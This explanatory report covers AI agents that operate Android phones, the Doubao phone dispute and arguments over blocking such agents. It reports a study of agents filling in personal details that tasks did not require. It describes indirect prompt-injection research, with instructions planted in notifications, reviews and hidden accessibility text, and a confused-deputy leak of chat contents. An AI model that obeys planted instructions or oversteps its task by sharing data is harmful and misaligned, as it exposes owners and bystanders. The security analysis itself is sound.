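# Security risks of giving an AI agent accessibility-level control of a phone

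## What it means to let an AI agent read and operate a phone

An AI phone agent is a program that operates a smartphone for its owner. The owner types or speaks a goal, such as reordering last week's groceries, and an AI model works out which app to open and what to tap and type on each screen. Earlier phone automation used scripts, which needed a programmer to write out every case beforehand. *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes the change from scripts to agents built on general-purpose models, which can handle apps and situations that nobody scripted, from messaging and shopping to payments.

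To read and operate a phone, an AI agent needs accessibility-level control, the ability to read the screen and to tap, swipe and type in any app. This gives it nearly as much control as the owner has. A phone typically holds its owner's messages, email, photos and bank app, and receives the codes used to verify logins, so whoever steers the agent can reach all of these. On Android, software can get accessibility-level control in three ways, all of which are exceptions to the rule that isolates apps from one another.

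### How Android keeps apps apart

Android treats each app like a separate user of a shared computer. Each app has its own user ID and runs in its own process, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces the separation. In an example from the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, an app that tries to read another app's data or dial the phone without permission fails because its user ID lacks the privileges. Escaping this sandbox generally requires breaking the kernel's security. Apps can still share data, but the app that owns the data decides what to share and how.

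Similarly, an ordinary app can send taps and keystrokes only to its own windows. Sending them to any other window requires a special permission, INJECT_EVENTS, according to the permission list in the Android Open Source Project's source code. So a game can't press the bank app's Pay button, just as it can't open the bank app's files.

Assistive software could not work under those rules. A screen reader for a blind user has to read aloud whatever app is open, and a switch system for someone who can't use a touchscreen has to press buttons in any app. Android therefore offers the accessibility service, a feature that lets an approved app read and operate the others. Google's developer reference *AccessibilityService* limits its proper use to helping people with disabilities. The kernel still prevents the service from opening another app's files, but the service can read what that app puts on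 the screen. Even a bank app with well-protected files displays the balance and the payment form once its owner has logged in.

### Three routes past the separation

An agent that uses the accessibility service is an app on the phone. Android gives it the accessibility tree, a structured list of the text, buttons and labels in the open windows, and notifies it when a window or text changes or a notification arrives. The agent can then perform gestures, go back or home, open the notifications, lock the screen and draw its own windows over other apps. It can also take screenshots, except of windows that an app has marked as secure. The Mintlify-hosted documentation for PhoneClaw, a phone-control project, lists similar abilities: tapping by label or position, swiping, typing into fields and extracting all the text on the screen.

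Only the owner can turn on an accessibility service, and must do so in the phone's settings. It stops when the owner turns it off there or when the service disables itself. A developer may restrict a service to particular apps, but the owner can only turn it on or off.

Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* prohibits apps on Google Play from using the service to plan and carry out actions autonomously. The rule took effect on 28 January 2026. Google (2025) argued that such apps can change settings without permission, get around Android's privacy controls and act without the user's knowledge or consent. The policy still allows fixed "if this happens, do that" scripts. It also allows verified accessibility tools to act autonomously if this serves their core purpose of assisting disabled people, but a general voice assistant doesn't qualify merely because it would help some users with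 motor impairments. The policy doesn't apply to an agent that the owner installs from outside Google Play, but owners can turn on Android's optional Advanced Protection mode to block accessibility access. In March 2026, Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps that misuse accessibility* described a test in which the mode refused this access to an app that was not an accessibility tool. The mode also revokes access that the owner gave such apps earlier.

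Another way to control the phone is from a computer, through the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), a developer tool for controlling a connected phone. The agent program runs on the computer. It requests a screenshot, then sends back the coordinates of a tap or a string of characters. Unlike screen control alone, ADB can also install apps, copy files in both directions and open a command shell on the phone.

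The owner has to take several deliberate steps to allow this. Google's *Android Debug Bridge (adb)* lists them: make the hidden developer options visible, switch on USB debugging, and accept the computer's cryptographic key in a dialog on the unlocked phone. For a wireless connection, the owner pairs the two devices with a code. The pairing lasts until the owner sets the phone to forget the computer or revokes its debugging authorisations. From Android 17 on, the phone reconnects automatically when it joins a Wi-Fi network that the owner has marked as trusted for debugging. A pairing made for a short experiment can therefore still work months later. The key identifies the computer rather than the agent, so other ADB programs on the same machine can also use the connection.

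Much of the published testing concerns agents of this kind. All five open-source frameworks that Zhang and colleagues attacked run on a host machine and control the phone over ADB. Agents can also combine routes. In *Not an A11y*, Deivasigamani, Alvi and colleagues (2026) connected their test phones to a computer by ADB, but the agents they tested relied mainly on the accessibility tree to know what was on the screen. A weakness in how agents read that tree can therefore also affect agents that aren't installed as accessibility services.

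The remaining route is open only to software that the phone's maker builds in. The INJECT_EVENTS permission lets such software send key presses and touches to any window on the phone, and a companion permission, READ_FRAME_BUFFER, allows screen capture. INJECT_EVENTS is a "signature" permission, which Android gives only to software signed with the same cryptographic key as the system. Bayton, a reference site on managing Android devices, still listed it that way in 2026. The owner never sees a dialog requesting the permission and has no switch to revoke it, but can turn off the assistant that uses it if the maker provides for that. Zhang and colleagues count Samsung's Bixby, Xiaomi's XiaoAi and ByteDance's Doubao among the built-in agents with privileged access to the system.

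Google is preparing a narrower version of this route. Under Google's *Android Computer Control*, a preinstalled assistant needs a privileged permission from the phone's maker, and the system also shows the owner a dialog asking for permission to control the particular apps. One session covers at most six apps, and only one session can run at a time. The apps run on a virtual display in the background, where the assistant takes screenshots and simulates taps, swipes and typing, and the owner can take over. In 2026, Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* still described this as an upcoming feature. The same page contrasts it with AppFunctions, which lets an app's developer choose which functions an agent may call, so the agent doesn't have to navigate the app's screens.

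Google's assistant, Gemini, already automates some apps. According to Google's *The Intelligent OS*, users can watch its progress and switch to manual control at any point, and Gemini is designed to alert them before a purchase. heise online's *Gemini for Android becomes agentic* adds that the user still makes the payment. On phones that an employer fully manages, the administrator can restrict automation, but it is allowed by default, according to Bayton's *Android 17 enterprise features* (2026).

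### One errand, screen by screen

Whatever the route, the agent works in a loop of observing, deciding and acting. For agents on a computer, Zhang and colleagues break it into seven steps:

1. The owner gives the task.
2. The agent requests a screenshot.
3. The phone captures its screen and sends the image over.
4. The agent draws numbered boxes around the buttons and fields, and sends the result to an AI model together with the task and a history of its actions so far.
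5. The model picks an action, for instance "tap element 3".
6. The agent turns this into a command for the phone.
7. The screen changes, and the loop starts again at the second step.

The loop ends when the model signals that the task is complete, an error stops it, or it reaches a maximum number of rounds. An agent that works from the accessibility tree runs the same loop, using the tree in addition to the screenshot or instead of it.

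Suppose the owner asks the agent to find out when a friend, Ana, wants to have dinner, then book a table and let Ana know. The right-hand column below illustrates what such screens commonly show and is not based on measurements.

| Screen | What the agent does there | What it sees that the errand didn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Home screen | Opens the messaging app | Which other apps the owner has: a bank, a clinic, a dating service |
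| List of chats | Opens the chat with Ana | Names of other contacts and the first line of each one's latest message |
| Chat with Ana | Reads "Friday at eight?" | Earlier messages about Ana's health, her address, a photo |
| Restaurant search | Enters the area, the time and two guests | The owner's past bookings, advertisements, strangers' reviews |
| Booking form | Picks a table and confirms | The owner's phone number and email, the last digits of a saved card |
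| The same form, with a notification across the top | Nothing | A one-time code from the owner's bank |
| Chat with Ana | Types and sends the reply | Whatever Ana has written in the meantime |

The agent receives more information than its task needs because it has to look at a screen before it can tell which part matters, and a screenshot captures everything on the screen. If the model runs on a company's servers, as is common, the phone also sends each of these screens to them. The accessibility tree can contain even more than the owner can see, because apps may put text in it that they never display.

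Other people wrote a good part of that extra content. Ana wrote the messages, strangers wrote the reviews, and an advertiser paid for the banner in the search results. The agent reads all of it while making a booking.

### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

An AI agent operating a phone receives its owner's request in the same stream of text as the messages and web pages it reads. Ana's message asking "Friday at eight?" should influence what the agent does, but an instruction to the agent hidden in a restaurant review should not. The model has to work out from the wording and context which text carries any authority. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by planting text in material that an AI will read, and the AI follows it as if its user had written it.

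Deivasigamani and colleagues study indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker leaves text where the agent will come across it, without ever communicating with the agent. They planted instructions in nine places, including a notification, a web page's terms and conditions, a calendar entry, a shopping list and the notes field of a contact. One test app displayed harmless text and put the instruction only in the accessibility tree, which the agent reads but the owner doesn't see. In all of these tests, the attacker left the owner's request, the AI model and the agent's design unchanged.

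Android's sandbox gives little protection here because the agent can become a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone tricks into using its powers on their behalf. Someone who writes a restaurant review can't read the phone owner's chats, but the agent can, and it can also type into the restaurant's booking form. If text planted in the review gets the agent to copy something from a chat into the form, the attacker obtains it. The sequence breaks no rule that the kernel enforces, because the agent is allowed to read the screen and fill in the field. Engineers usually fix a confused deputy by making it check on whose behalf each request is made. That is harder for an agent, because its requests all arrive as text with no reliable mark of who wrote them.

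### How researchers count a successful attack

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reached a stated goal. A rate of 0.150 means that 15 attempts in 100 succeeded. The rate depends heavily on what the testers count as reaching the goal, since an agent can complete only some of the steps toward it.

In eight of the nine places where they planted text, Deivasigamani and colleagues used the same harmless goal of getting the agent to leave its task, open the phone's settings, look up the build number (which identifies the software version) and include it in its answer. They read the logs of each trial by hand and distinguished several outcomes. The agent may read the planted text and ignore it, or mention it to the owner, and neither counts against the agent. It may adopt the instruction, which then appears in its reasoning or plan. It may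 act on the instruction, for instance by opening the settings. The attack succeeds only if the build number appears in the agent's responses or logs.

The most resistant combination tested, an agent framework called Mobile-Use running on the Qwen3.6 model, shows the difference. Over 40 trials, it adopted the planted instruction in 13 (a rate of 0.325), acted on it in 11 (0.275) and completed it in 6 (0.150). The completion rate alone leaves out five trials in which the agent had left its owner's task and begun the attacker's. How much that matters depends on the attacker's goal. An unfinished search for a build number does the owner no harm, but some harmful actions, such as sending a message, can be completed with a single tap.

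These rates also don't measure how often owners meet such attacks in daily life. In every trial, the researchers placed the planted text where the agent would encounter it, so the rates are closer to the chance that an agent fails once an attack is present. Deivasigamani and colleagues ran only five trials of each combination of attack, model and configuration, all on one family of phones. They present the rates as descriptions of the systems they tested, not as precise estimates for agents in general. The adoption figure is the least reliable of the three because it rests partly on the agent's written reasoning, which may be incomplete or may not match what the model did. The logs provide firmer evidence of taps and opened apps.

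### Three views

People disagree about whether phone owners should be able to give software this much control. One view is that apps and banks should block such agents, because an app cannot reliably distinguish an agent carrying out its owner's request from a hijacked one, or from a banking trojan pressing the same buttons. Others hold that the agent is the user's authorised assistant and may do anything in an app that the owner may do there, as long as the owner has agreed to it and can intervene. A third view is that control through the screen is unsafe by design, regardless of who has agreed to it, because the agent is guided by text that anyone can write and can control every app even when a task needs only two.

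## The view that apps and banks should shut such agents out

Banks and app operators that want to keep phone agents out first cite fraud. They run systems meant to detect when something other than the customer, such as an agent, is operating an account. They also ask who pays when an agent sends money to the wrong person, and they object that people who write to a phone's owner never agreed to let a company's AI read their messages. The dispute escalated in China in December 2025, when ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the phone maker ZTE launched a phone with a built-in agent called Doubao.

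### What happened to the Doubao phone

The Nubia M153 went on sale to developers and people in the industry on 1 December 2025 for 3,499 yuan (about $495). Its assistant carries out spoken requests across several apps, such as placing an order, tracking a parcel or replying to a message. Lv, Li and Zheng report in *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent* that the phone gave the assistant the system permission INJECT_EVENTS, so it doesn't depend on the accessibility service or a debugging connection.

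Within two days, users reported that WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, had logged them out after the assistant tried to operate it, with a message about an abnormal login environment. ByteDance withdrew the assistant's ability to operate WeChat on 3 December, according to the timeline in 符's *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”* (2026). The Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank apps warned users to disable the assistant before continuing. Soon afterwards, Pandaily's *Doubao AI Phone Faces App Compatibility Issues Following Launch* (2025) reported that the shopping app Taobao and three other Alibaba apps were refusing logins from the phone. Tencent's game Honor of Kings ran only if the player started it by hand.

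WeChat said it had taken no specific action and that users might have triggered its existing security and risk controls. This is plausible, since a system that looks for software operating an account would catch Doubao even if nobody at Tencent had decided to target it. Alibaba's refusals are harder to explain this way because, according to Pandaily, they happened when users opened the apps themselves. Alibaba's apps seem to have reacted to the phone, regardless of what the agent was doing.

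Terms of service played a smaller part. Tencent Games forbids the use of unauthorised third-party software, plug-ins or systems with its games and related services (吕, 2026, *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列*). Outside China, Amazon had relied on its terms a month earlier when it sued Perplexity, whose browser agent shopped on users' behalf. The same article also mentions guidelines that a Chinese standards committee published on the day the phone came out, under which agents must not simulate a user to get past an app's verification.

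ByteDance and ZTE's Nubia brand released a consumer model, the NaviX Ultra, in September 2026, with a protocol that lets developers refuse the assistant altogether. *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单，腾讯阿里快手美团关联生态应用榜上有名* (罗, 2026) reports that they can instead forbid only certain operations, such as screenshots, simulated input or changes to content. According to 界面新闻's *含DeepSeek、微信等，151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手*, for the first 30 days the assistant could operate only system apps, ZTE's and ByteDance's own apps and a few whose developers had agreed in advance. Since 14 October, it has gradually been gaining access to other apps unless their developers object.

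Many companies did object. Yicai's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao Phone* counted 65 apps linked to Tencent and 23 linked to Alibaba on the October list, along with the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, China Merchants Bank and the three big telecom operators. Other reports of the same list gave totals of up to 155. By 22 October the total was 166, according to 凤凰网科技's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026), and Doubao had stopped operating finance apps, including banking, payment and lending apps. Owners can still install these apps and use them by hand.

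On 24 September, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Honor of Kings had warned them about their device and logged them out. Doubao's team said the assistant had performed no operations in Tencent's games. Three weeks later, Yicai described the cause as unconfirmed. If the game's controls were responsible, they shut out people who were playing by hand.

### Why an app cannot identify an agent

The operators' argument about identity applies to all three kinds of agent, and it goes roughly like this:

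1. A bank's app has to stop malware that operates the phone in the customer's place.
2. An agent does the same things as that malware: it reads the screen, presses buttons and types.
3. Android doesn't give the app proof of which program made a tap, or of whether the owner asked for it.
4. If the app accepts the agent's taps, it will therefore also accept similar taps from malware.
5. So it has to relax its defences or block the agent.

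People often overstate the third step, because the way software touches a screen can reveal that it isn't a person. Sacks (2026), in *China's Agentic AI Controversy*, writes that the banks found it impossible to distinguish the agent's actions from the user's. Sun (2025) likewise describes an assistant with this permission as operating any app "just like a real person". That is true of a tap's effect, since the app responds as it would to a finger.

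Zhu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Turing Test on Screen*, recorded people and several research agents using 21 apps on the same model of Xiaomi phone, then trained two standard classifiers to tell the people from the agents. On social media apps, the classifiers were right about 98% and 100% of the time. Doubao wasn't among the agents, but a security specialist quoted in Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025) attributed its troubles to the patterns that simulated taps leave, which platforms treat as signs of bot activity. Zhu and colleagues also found that developers can make an agent harder to recognise, so apps can't rely on detection staying this accurate.

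The argument still holds after this correction, because a bank needs to know which software is pressing the buttons and whose instructions it is following, not just that software is pressing them. Zhu and colleagues say that Doubao's behaviour looked the same as a malicious script's to platforms such as WeChat. Android could in principle attach a signed label to each tap, naming the program that made it. That would distinguish Doubao from a banking trojan, but the label would be the same whether Doubao was following its owner's instructions or had been hijacked.

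ByteDance's protocol doesn't help apps tell the assistant from malware either. It commits the assistant, Doubao, to staying out of apps that refuse it, but malware isn't bound by that commitment. An app that allows Doubao still has to work out whether a given tap came from Doubao. As Yicai describes it, the protocol records a developer's permissions but gives the app no way to check the source of a tap.

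The last step of the identity argument is weak because an app has options between allowing everything and blocking everything. A manager at a city commercial bank in eastern China that had refused Doubao suggested one to the news service Jwview, in a report that appears in FintecDaily's *豆包手机想替你管钱包，多家银行说“不”* (2026). When a simulated tap is about to land on a payment button, the system could demand a fingerprint, a face or voice check, or a hardware key. The system would still have to detect the simulated tap, and the check wouldn't stop the agent from reading the account balance, but the bank could protect transfers without banning the agent from every screen. When agents call functions directly, as in Google's AppFunctions, there are no taps to interpret. The identity argument is therefore a good reason to keep simulated taps away from payments and logins, but a much weaker reason to stop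 an agent from looking up a train time.

### Who pays, and whose messages the agent reads

The same bank manager worried about the safety of customers' money, leaks of sensitive data and unclear liability. Liu Xingliang, who heads the internet research institute DCCI, pointed out in the report that most wrong taps can be redone correctly, while a transfer or a share trade is often hard to reverse. A bank also has to judge whether a transaction reflects what its customer wants, and Liu thinks it would have to reassess its checks once a third party's agent is doing the tapping. Wang Pengbo, a finance analyst, called it rational to refuse outside agents as long as banks have no mature way to assign responsibility for what those agents do.

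The evidence from China doesn't establish the stronger claim, sometimes made by defenders of blocking, that banks carry the losses. FintecDaily's own commentary says that the law doesn't divide responsibility among the customer, the bank and the agent's provider, and neither the manager nor the analysts cited any loss that Doubao had caused. Still, a bank can have reason to refuse agents without being sure it would have to cover a loss. It gains little when an agent saves its customer a minute, and it may face a long dispute if the agent empties the account.

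The objection about other people's messages applies even if the agent never presses a wrong button, because the agent still reads them. The bank manager gave the examples of private chats and notifications that screen capture picks up incidentally. Sacks points to bystanders, whose data is in shared chats and files. A phone's owner can hardly consent on behalf of a friend who wrote to them about an illness, even though they can consent to the agent reading their own bank balance.

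Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, objected mainly to the upload of users' screens. Zheng (2026) reported in *Tencent’s Ma Praises Alibaba’s Qwen Integration, Pulls Up ByteDance’s Doubao Phone* that Ma told staff in January 2026 it was "extremely unsafe and irresponsible" to record users' screens with "gray-market plug-ins" and send the recordings to the cloud. "Plug-ins" is a poor description of an assistant that the phone's maker built in, but the upload does happen. According to an industry expert whom Sacks cites, Doubao sends an image of the screen to the cloud at each step of a task that needs planning, and the servers process it without storing it. Sacks also describes a video, since removed, in which a user found their bank balance visible on other devices logged in to Doubao.

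An agent routinely captures whatever is on the screen, including the friend's message. The recipient could always show that message to someone or take a screenshot, but people do that only now and then, with a particular message in mind. Running the AI model on the phone itself would answer much of this objection, but proving the agent's identity to the app would not.

### What else blocking protects

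Apps that rely on advertising need people to look at them. Someone who asks an agent for the best-value phone may never see the products that Taobao would have recommended. Sacks writes that many developers hesitate to let agents in because they can lose data, traffic and advertising revenue. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said at a forum on the Doubao phone that the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". In 中国商报's *对豆包“说不” 互联网巨头争夺AI流量入口* (2026), Chen Xiaohua, who runs a research institute, says the dispute is about privacy and security on the surface, but more deeply about who controls the next way into the internet.

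Tencent and Alibaba are also building their own agents. In January 2026 Alibaba connected its Qwen assistant to Taobao, Alipay and its other services, and in June Tencent's WeChat began letting developers offer their services through its AI. Meituan, a delivery company, and Didi, a ride-hailing company, have joined WeChat's scheme but refuse ByteDance's agent, Doubao, which has apps from both companies on its refusal list.

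This seems to weaken the security argument, but the two agents differ technically. Under WeChat's rules, as 符 describes them, a developer authorises the AI to call its services or builds functions for it, whereas Doubao navigates the screen on its own. A company could therefore make the same choice purely for security or purely to keep ByteDance out.

Banks that refused have a believable safety argument, since they don't depend on customers lingering in their apps and an agent that moves money by mistake could hurt them badly. The AI chatbots DeepSeek and Kimi also refused. 吕 links the refusals by AI apps to competition and control, since Doubao could use a rival chatbot's screen to do a job while the user deals only with Doubao. WeChat and Taobao have both safety and competitive reasons to refuse, but the list of refusals doesn't include a reason for any app.

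Unnamed sources on Tencent's side, quoted on the investment platform Webull in December 2025, said that the logouts had nothing to do with competition. This is thin evidence, but Tencent's privacy complaint does predate Doubao. In 2017 the company reported Huawei to regulators over a phone that suggested restaurants based on WeChat conversations, according to an AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025). Huawei was a powerful company with its own plans for the phone, so either privacy or competition could explain that episode too.

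The identity problem is just as real when blocking is profitable, but profit affects how operators respond to it. A company that gains traffic by blocking a rival's agent has little reason to work on a narrower defence that would let the agent in.

### Disabled users

Blocking agents can also hurt people who don't use them. An app that refuses to run whenever an accessibility service is on will shut out agents that use one, but also blind customers who use a screen reader. An app trying to block Doubao can avoid this problem by looking for injected taps instead of accessibility services.

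Sacks describes a study in which the Nanfang Compliance Technology Research Institute examined six Chinese phones with AI agents. The agents used accessibility permissions to read and operate the screen without notifying the user, and some phones left the permission on after the agent had hailed a ride. Developers who wanted to shut out these agents might well have their apps check for active accessibility services, but that check would also catch screen readers.

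Neither WeChat's public explanation nor the bank manager's remarks address disabled customers. Operators could avoid locking many of them out by exempting verified accessibility tools, as Google does. A screen reader would then keep working in the bank's app, but someone who can't use a touchscreen and relies on a general-purpose agent would still be locked out.

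## The view that the agent is the user's authorised assistant

Defenders of phone agents argue that because a phone's owner is allowed to read everything on the screen and press every button, the owner can also give that job to a helper, provided that the owner chose the helper and can stop it. They see the agent much like a relative who holds the phone and presses the buttons for someone who can't use a touchscreen. Few people would say that the relative was breaking into the bank's app.

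### The case for delegation

In Weibo posts in December 2025, Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's video app Douyin, argued that nothing the user has permitted violates privacy, so talk of intrusion and hacking was misplaced. To hail a ride, for example, the agent needs the phone's location, a ride-hailing app, a map, traffic reports and a way to pay, and Li argued that it may use all of them because the phone's owner has authorised it. Older software also needs permissions, such as access to the phone's location for a navigation app or to the microphone for a voice call.

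Liu Xiaochun, who teaches law at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gave a more careful version of this view in China Daily (2025). Liu argued that an agent that enters other apps for its user is lawfully expressing the user's intent if the user has explicitly authorised it and the handling of personal information follows the rules. Perplexity defended its browser agent against Amazon's lawsuit on similar grounds, arguing that users have a right to use AI tools independently (Li, Lv and Zheng, 2025, *WeChat, Chinese Banking Apps Block ByteDance's New AI Mobile Agent*).

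The phones in the Nanfang study that Sacks describes would fail Liu's first condition, because their agents used accessibility permissions without notifying the user.

Another practical argument is that software can operate some apps only through their screens. Wallstreetcn's *Doubao seizes the entrance, poked the hornet's nest* (2025) points out that an agent needs the developer's authorisation to call an app's functions, but not to use its screen. An agent that uses the screen can renew a library book in an app that nobody has updated for years. Screen access also keeps companies from deciding which assistants their customers may use.

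That worry has some basis. According to 钛媒体's *关于豆包手机二代，我最关心这10个问题*, Tencent's customer service confirmed in July 2026 that WeChat was working with Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo to let their assistants communicate with it directly. ByteDance's Doubao was not on the list. Tencent employees said the company prefers this method to screen control because it is safer and easier to keep within the rules, but that doesn't explain why Tencent chose these partners.

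Other makers have built screen control. According to a Goldman Sachs report cited by Wallstreetcn, Xiaomi's assistant could operate most mainstream apps, including Taobao and Meituan, but not WeChat. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan criticises what it calls "invasive" agents, but its *侵入式Agent产业治理白皮书* (2026) credits Google's Gemini with setting the pattern for operating a phone at system level. Honor has been more cautious. In September 2026, 钛媒体 reported Sun Jianfa, who runs Honor's MagicOS software, as saying that the company had developed and tested automatic execution. He said the feature was still going through regulatory certification, so it needed a regulator's approval as well as the owner's.

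### What ByteDance promised and what it gave up

ByteDance's Doubao team published its first defence on Weibo on 3 December 2025. According to a summary by Li and colleagues, the team denied any malicious hacking and said that the assistant used the INJECT_EVENTS permission only with the user's explicit consent. The team also said that the assistant would not make payments or verify the user's identity on their behalf, and that ByteDance would neither store screen content in the cloud nor train its models on it.

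The storage promise still allows the assistant to upload screenshots for processing, and Positive Technologies' *AI‑powered smartphone* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm DARKNAVY observed it doing so. The removed video of a bank balance appearing on a user's other devices is harder to reconcile with the promise, since the balance presumably reached them through a server.

ByteDance gave more detail in a white paper, which the confidential-computing company Phala translated in *Doubao Phone* (2025). The phone encrypts what it sends, and pseudonyms replace the user's and the device's identifiers. The servers mask identifying details before the model processes a request, then destroy the data and the encryption key. ByteDance also promised not to use sensitive information for training "by default", which is a weaker promise than never using it. Owners can't yet check much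 of this themselves. ByteDance described remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software a server is running, as a long-term project.

On 5 December the team announced limits on what the assistant would do:

- It restricted the use of the agent to collect points or rewards in apps.
- It suspended the agent's operation of banking, online payment and other finance apps.
- It suspended the agent in some competitive games, to keep them fair.

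In the same statement, ByteDance asked for clear, predictable rules and warned against a one-size-fits-all approach that would deny users their legitimate right to use AI. It called the finance suspension temporary, but finance apps were still off limits in October 2026.

These limits fit badly with the claim that the owner's permission is enough. PANews' *Doubao Mobile issued a statement regarding adjustments* (2025) reports that the team said the assistant already required authorisation for sensitive operations in finance apps, but suspended those operations anyway as a precaution. ByteDance may have given way to pressure, since banks had started to block the assistant that week. Even so, it accepted in practice that the owner's permission didn't settle whether an agent should operate a bank account.

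The limits on games and rewards protect other people. An owner can't authorise an agent to play a ranked match for them, just as they couldn't fairly send a better player in their place. The company that pays a reward for daily visits also has a say in whether a program may collect it. An owner can therefore delegate only actions that somebody else may perform for them, whether the helper is an agent or a person.

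ByteDance went further with its protocol of September 2026, which lets developers refuse. That option would be unnecessary if the owner's authorisation were sufficient. Owners must consent explicitly, but ByteDance treats developers' silence as permission and makes their apps available after the notice period. 每日经济新闻, a Chinese business newspaper, reported that ByteDance would open these apps according to their level of risk. Developers who object later can still withdraw, and Yicai reports that Doubao promises to respond within three working days.

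### Where the safeguards act

Agent makers add safeguards beyond the owner's initial permission. The table lists what ByteDance promises for Doubao, an agent with system permissions. The identity check, the filter and the second confirmation come from the white paper, and the hand-over comes from the Weibo statement of 3 December. The September protocol lists the refused apps, and 钛媒体's account of the consumer version describes the action log. That version also added the fingerprint check, according to 智东西's *豆包手机助手正式版突然官宣，跨App办事能力暴涨，努比亚新机首发* (2026). The promise about secure screens comes from a technical note reported in GMT8 Press' *Tofu Pocket Mobile Assistant* (2025).

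| Safeguard | Where it acts | What ByteDance promises |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | When someone calls the assistant on a locked phone | No sensitive operations or data without authentication; on the newer phone, the AI key reads the owner's fingerprint |
| List of refused apps | Before the agent operates an app | The agent stays out; developers can also set limits by page or by type of action |
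| Secure-screen mark | When the agent takes a screenshot | The agent can't capture protected content such as a bank's on-screen keyboard |
| Filter | On ByteDance's servers, on what enters and leaves the AI model | Detection of prompt injection, of actions that depart from the user's intent and of leaks of sensitive information |
| Second confirmation | Just before a high-risk action | The agent asks again before changing permissions, handling money or health data, controlling the device, acting on legal matters or doing something irreversible |
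| Hand-over | At payments and identity checks | The user completes these steps |
| Action log | Afterwards | App developers can trace what the agent decided and did |

If ordinary program code enforces the list of refused apps, the list has an advantage over the filter, because no planted text can make the agent open a forbidden app. Like the AI model, the filter has to tell whether a sentence on the screen is something to read or something to obey, which is difficult. The filter may catch attacks that the model misses, but ByteDance's white paper gives no figures for how many it catches or how often it blocks harmless requests.

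A second confirmation depends on the agent recognising that an action belongs to one of the listed kinds. A bank transfer clearly does, but telling a colleague why the owner missed a meeting may not, even though it could reveal an illness and can't be undone. Separately, owners may approve confirmation requests without reading them carefully.

Makers can also train the model to refuse planted instructions. This would protect every screen the model reads, including those in apps that no list covers. ByteDance doesn't mention such training in the white paper, so Doubao's published defence against prompt injection relies on the filter and the checks around the model.

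Open-source frameworks shift much of this responsibility to the owner. For example, Open-AutoGLM, from the Chinese AI company Zhipu, controls a phone from a computer over ADB. Anyone can read its code to see when the agent is supposed to stop and ask, which Doubao's owners can't do, but anyone can also edit the code so that the agent never asks. Owners who run the AI model on their own machine don't have to send the phone's screens to a vendor, but they also don't have a vendor's filter.

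ByteDance has since reduced its agent's reliance on screen control. According to 钛媒体, the consumer version first tries to work with an app through protocols designed for agents, and simulates taps only if that fails. This should remove some of the risk in apps that cooperate. The agent still has to rely on screen control in apps that offer agents no other means of access, which is where defenders think it is most useful.

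### What the owner has agreed to

When a planted restaurant review gets the agent to copy part of a private chat into the booking form, the phone's owner has agreed to the booking and to the agent reading the reviews, but not to the copying. Li Liang's comparison with navigation apps fails in this case because a navigation app uses the phone's location in ways its developer programmed, whereas an agent chooses its next action partly based on what strangers have written.

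A defender can answer that people also trick human assistants, and nobody concludes that assistants should be illegal. That is fair, but a human secretary who found an order in a restaurant review wouldn't normally think it came from the boss. The consent argument therefore depends on how often agents mistake text like this for their owner's instructions. An owner who knows the rate may reasonably accept the risk to their own money and data, but an owner who doesn't know it is agreeing to a risk they can't assess.

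An agent can exceed its owner's wishes even when no attacker is involved. Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested five leading AI models on 300 ordinary phone tasks in ten simulated apps, which recorded what the agents typed into each field. The most persistent failure across the models was filling in personal details that the task didn't require, which Tang and colleagues attribute to agents being too helpful. An owner who asks an agent to book a restaurant table hasn't agreed to share their date of birth just because the form has a field for it.

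Asking more often would help only up to a point. Wang Yuan, a data law scholar whom Sacks cites, argues that the company behind an autonomous agent can't determine the ultimate purpose of the information it collects, although ordinary consent rules assume it can. Wang recommends "dynamic" consent, which users adjust as the agent's work changes, but warns that too many pop-up boxes would interrupt users and stop being effective. Google's planned Android Computer Control is a compromise in which the owner approves particular apps instead of the whole phone or every tap. An owner who approves a messaging app and a restaurant app has still approved both of the apps involved in the restaurant example's leak.

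The owner is also less able to stop the agent when they aren't watching. The consumer version of Doubao has automatic commands, which run at a set time, at a set place or after a set event. One of ByteDance's examples, reported by 智东西, collects the past day's AI news at 11 each morning and posts a summary to a work group. The owner authorises this once, and the agent then reads pages that didn't exist when the owner agreed and sends messages to other people. If someone plants an instruction in one of those pages and the agent follows it, the owner may first hear of it from a colleague.

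*Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) reports that ByteDance offers phone operation as a beta feature and acknowledges that the agent's reliability needs work. 钛媒体 contrasts the official success rate of over 80%, measured in laboratory tests, with about 20% across seven phone agents in an independent test in February 2026. The tests differ, and the independent one predates the consumer version, but the results still suggest that owners shouldn't count on the agent to finish correctly when it works alone.

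Li also overlooks the other people whose words are on the phone when claiming that permission removes the privacy problem. Liu's second condition, that the handling of personal information must follow the rules, could cover them. However, the controls in ByteDance's white paper belong to the phone's owner, who chooses which apps the assistant may search, decides what its memory feature may record and can delete the results. A friend who sends a message has none of these controls and may not know that an agent will read it. The owner could protect the friend by keeping the agent out of the messaging app, but the agent could then no longer handle replies and dinner arrangements as intended.

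## The view that control through the screen is unsafe by design

Phone screens are designed for people. Someone booking a table can usually tell the restaurant's own text from a stranger's review or an advertisement, and can ignore unrelated notifications. Some security researchers think that software can't work from the screen safely, no matter who has agreed to it. Zou, Guo and colleagues at Tsinghua University made a detailed case for this view in *Blind Gods and Broken Screens* (February 2026). They trace the security failures of phone agents to the agents' reliance on the screen, whether an agent has system permissions, like ByteDance's Doubao, or uses ADB or the accessibility service.

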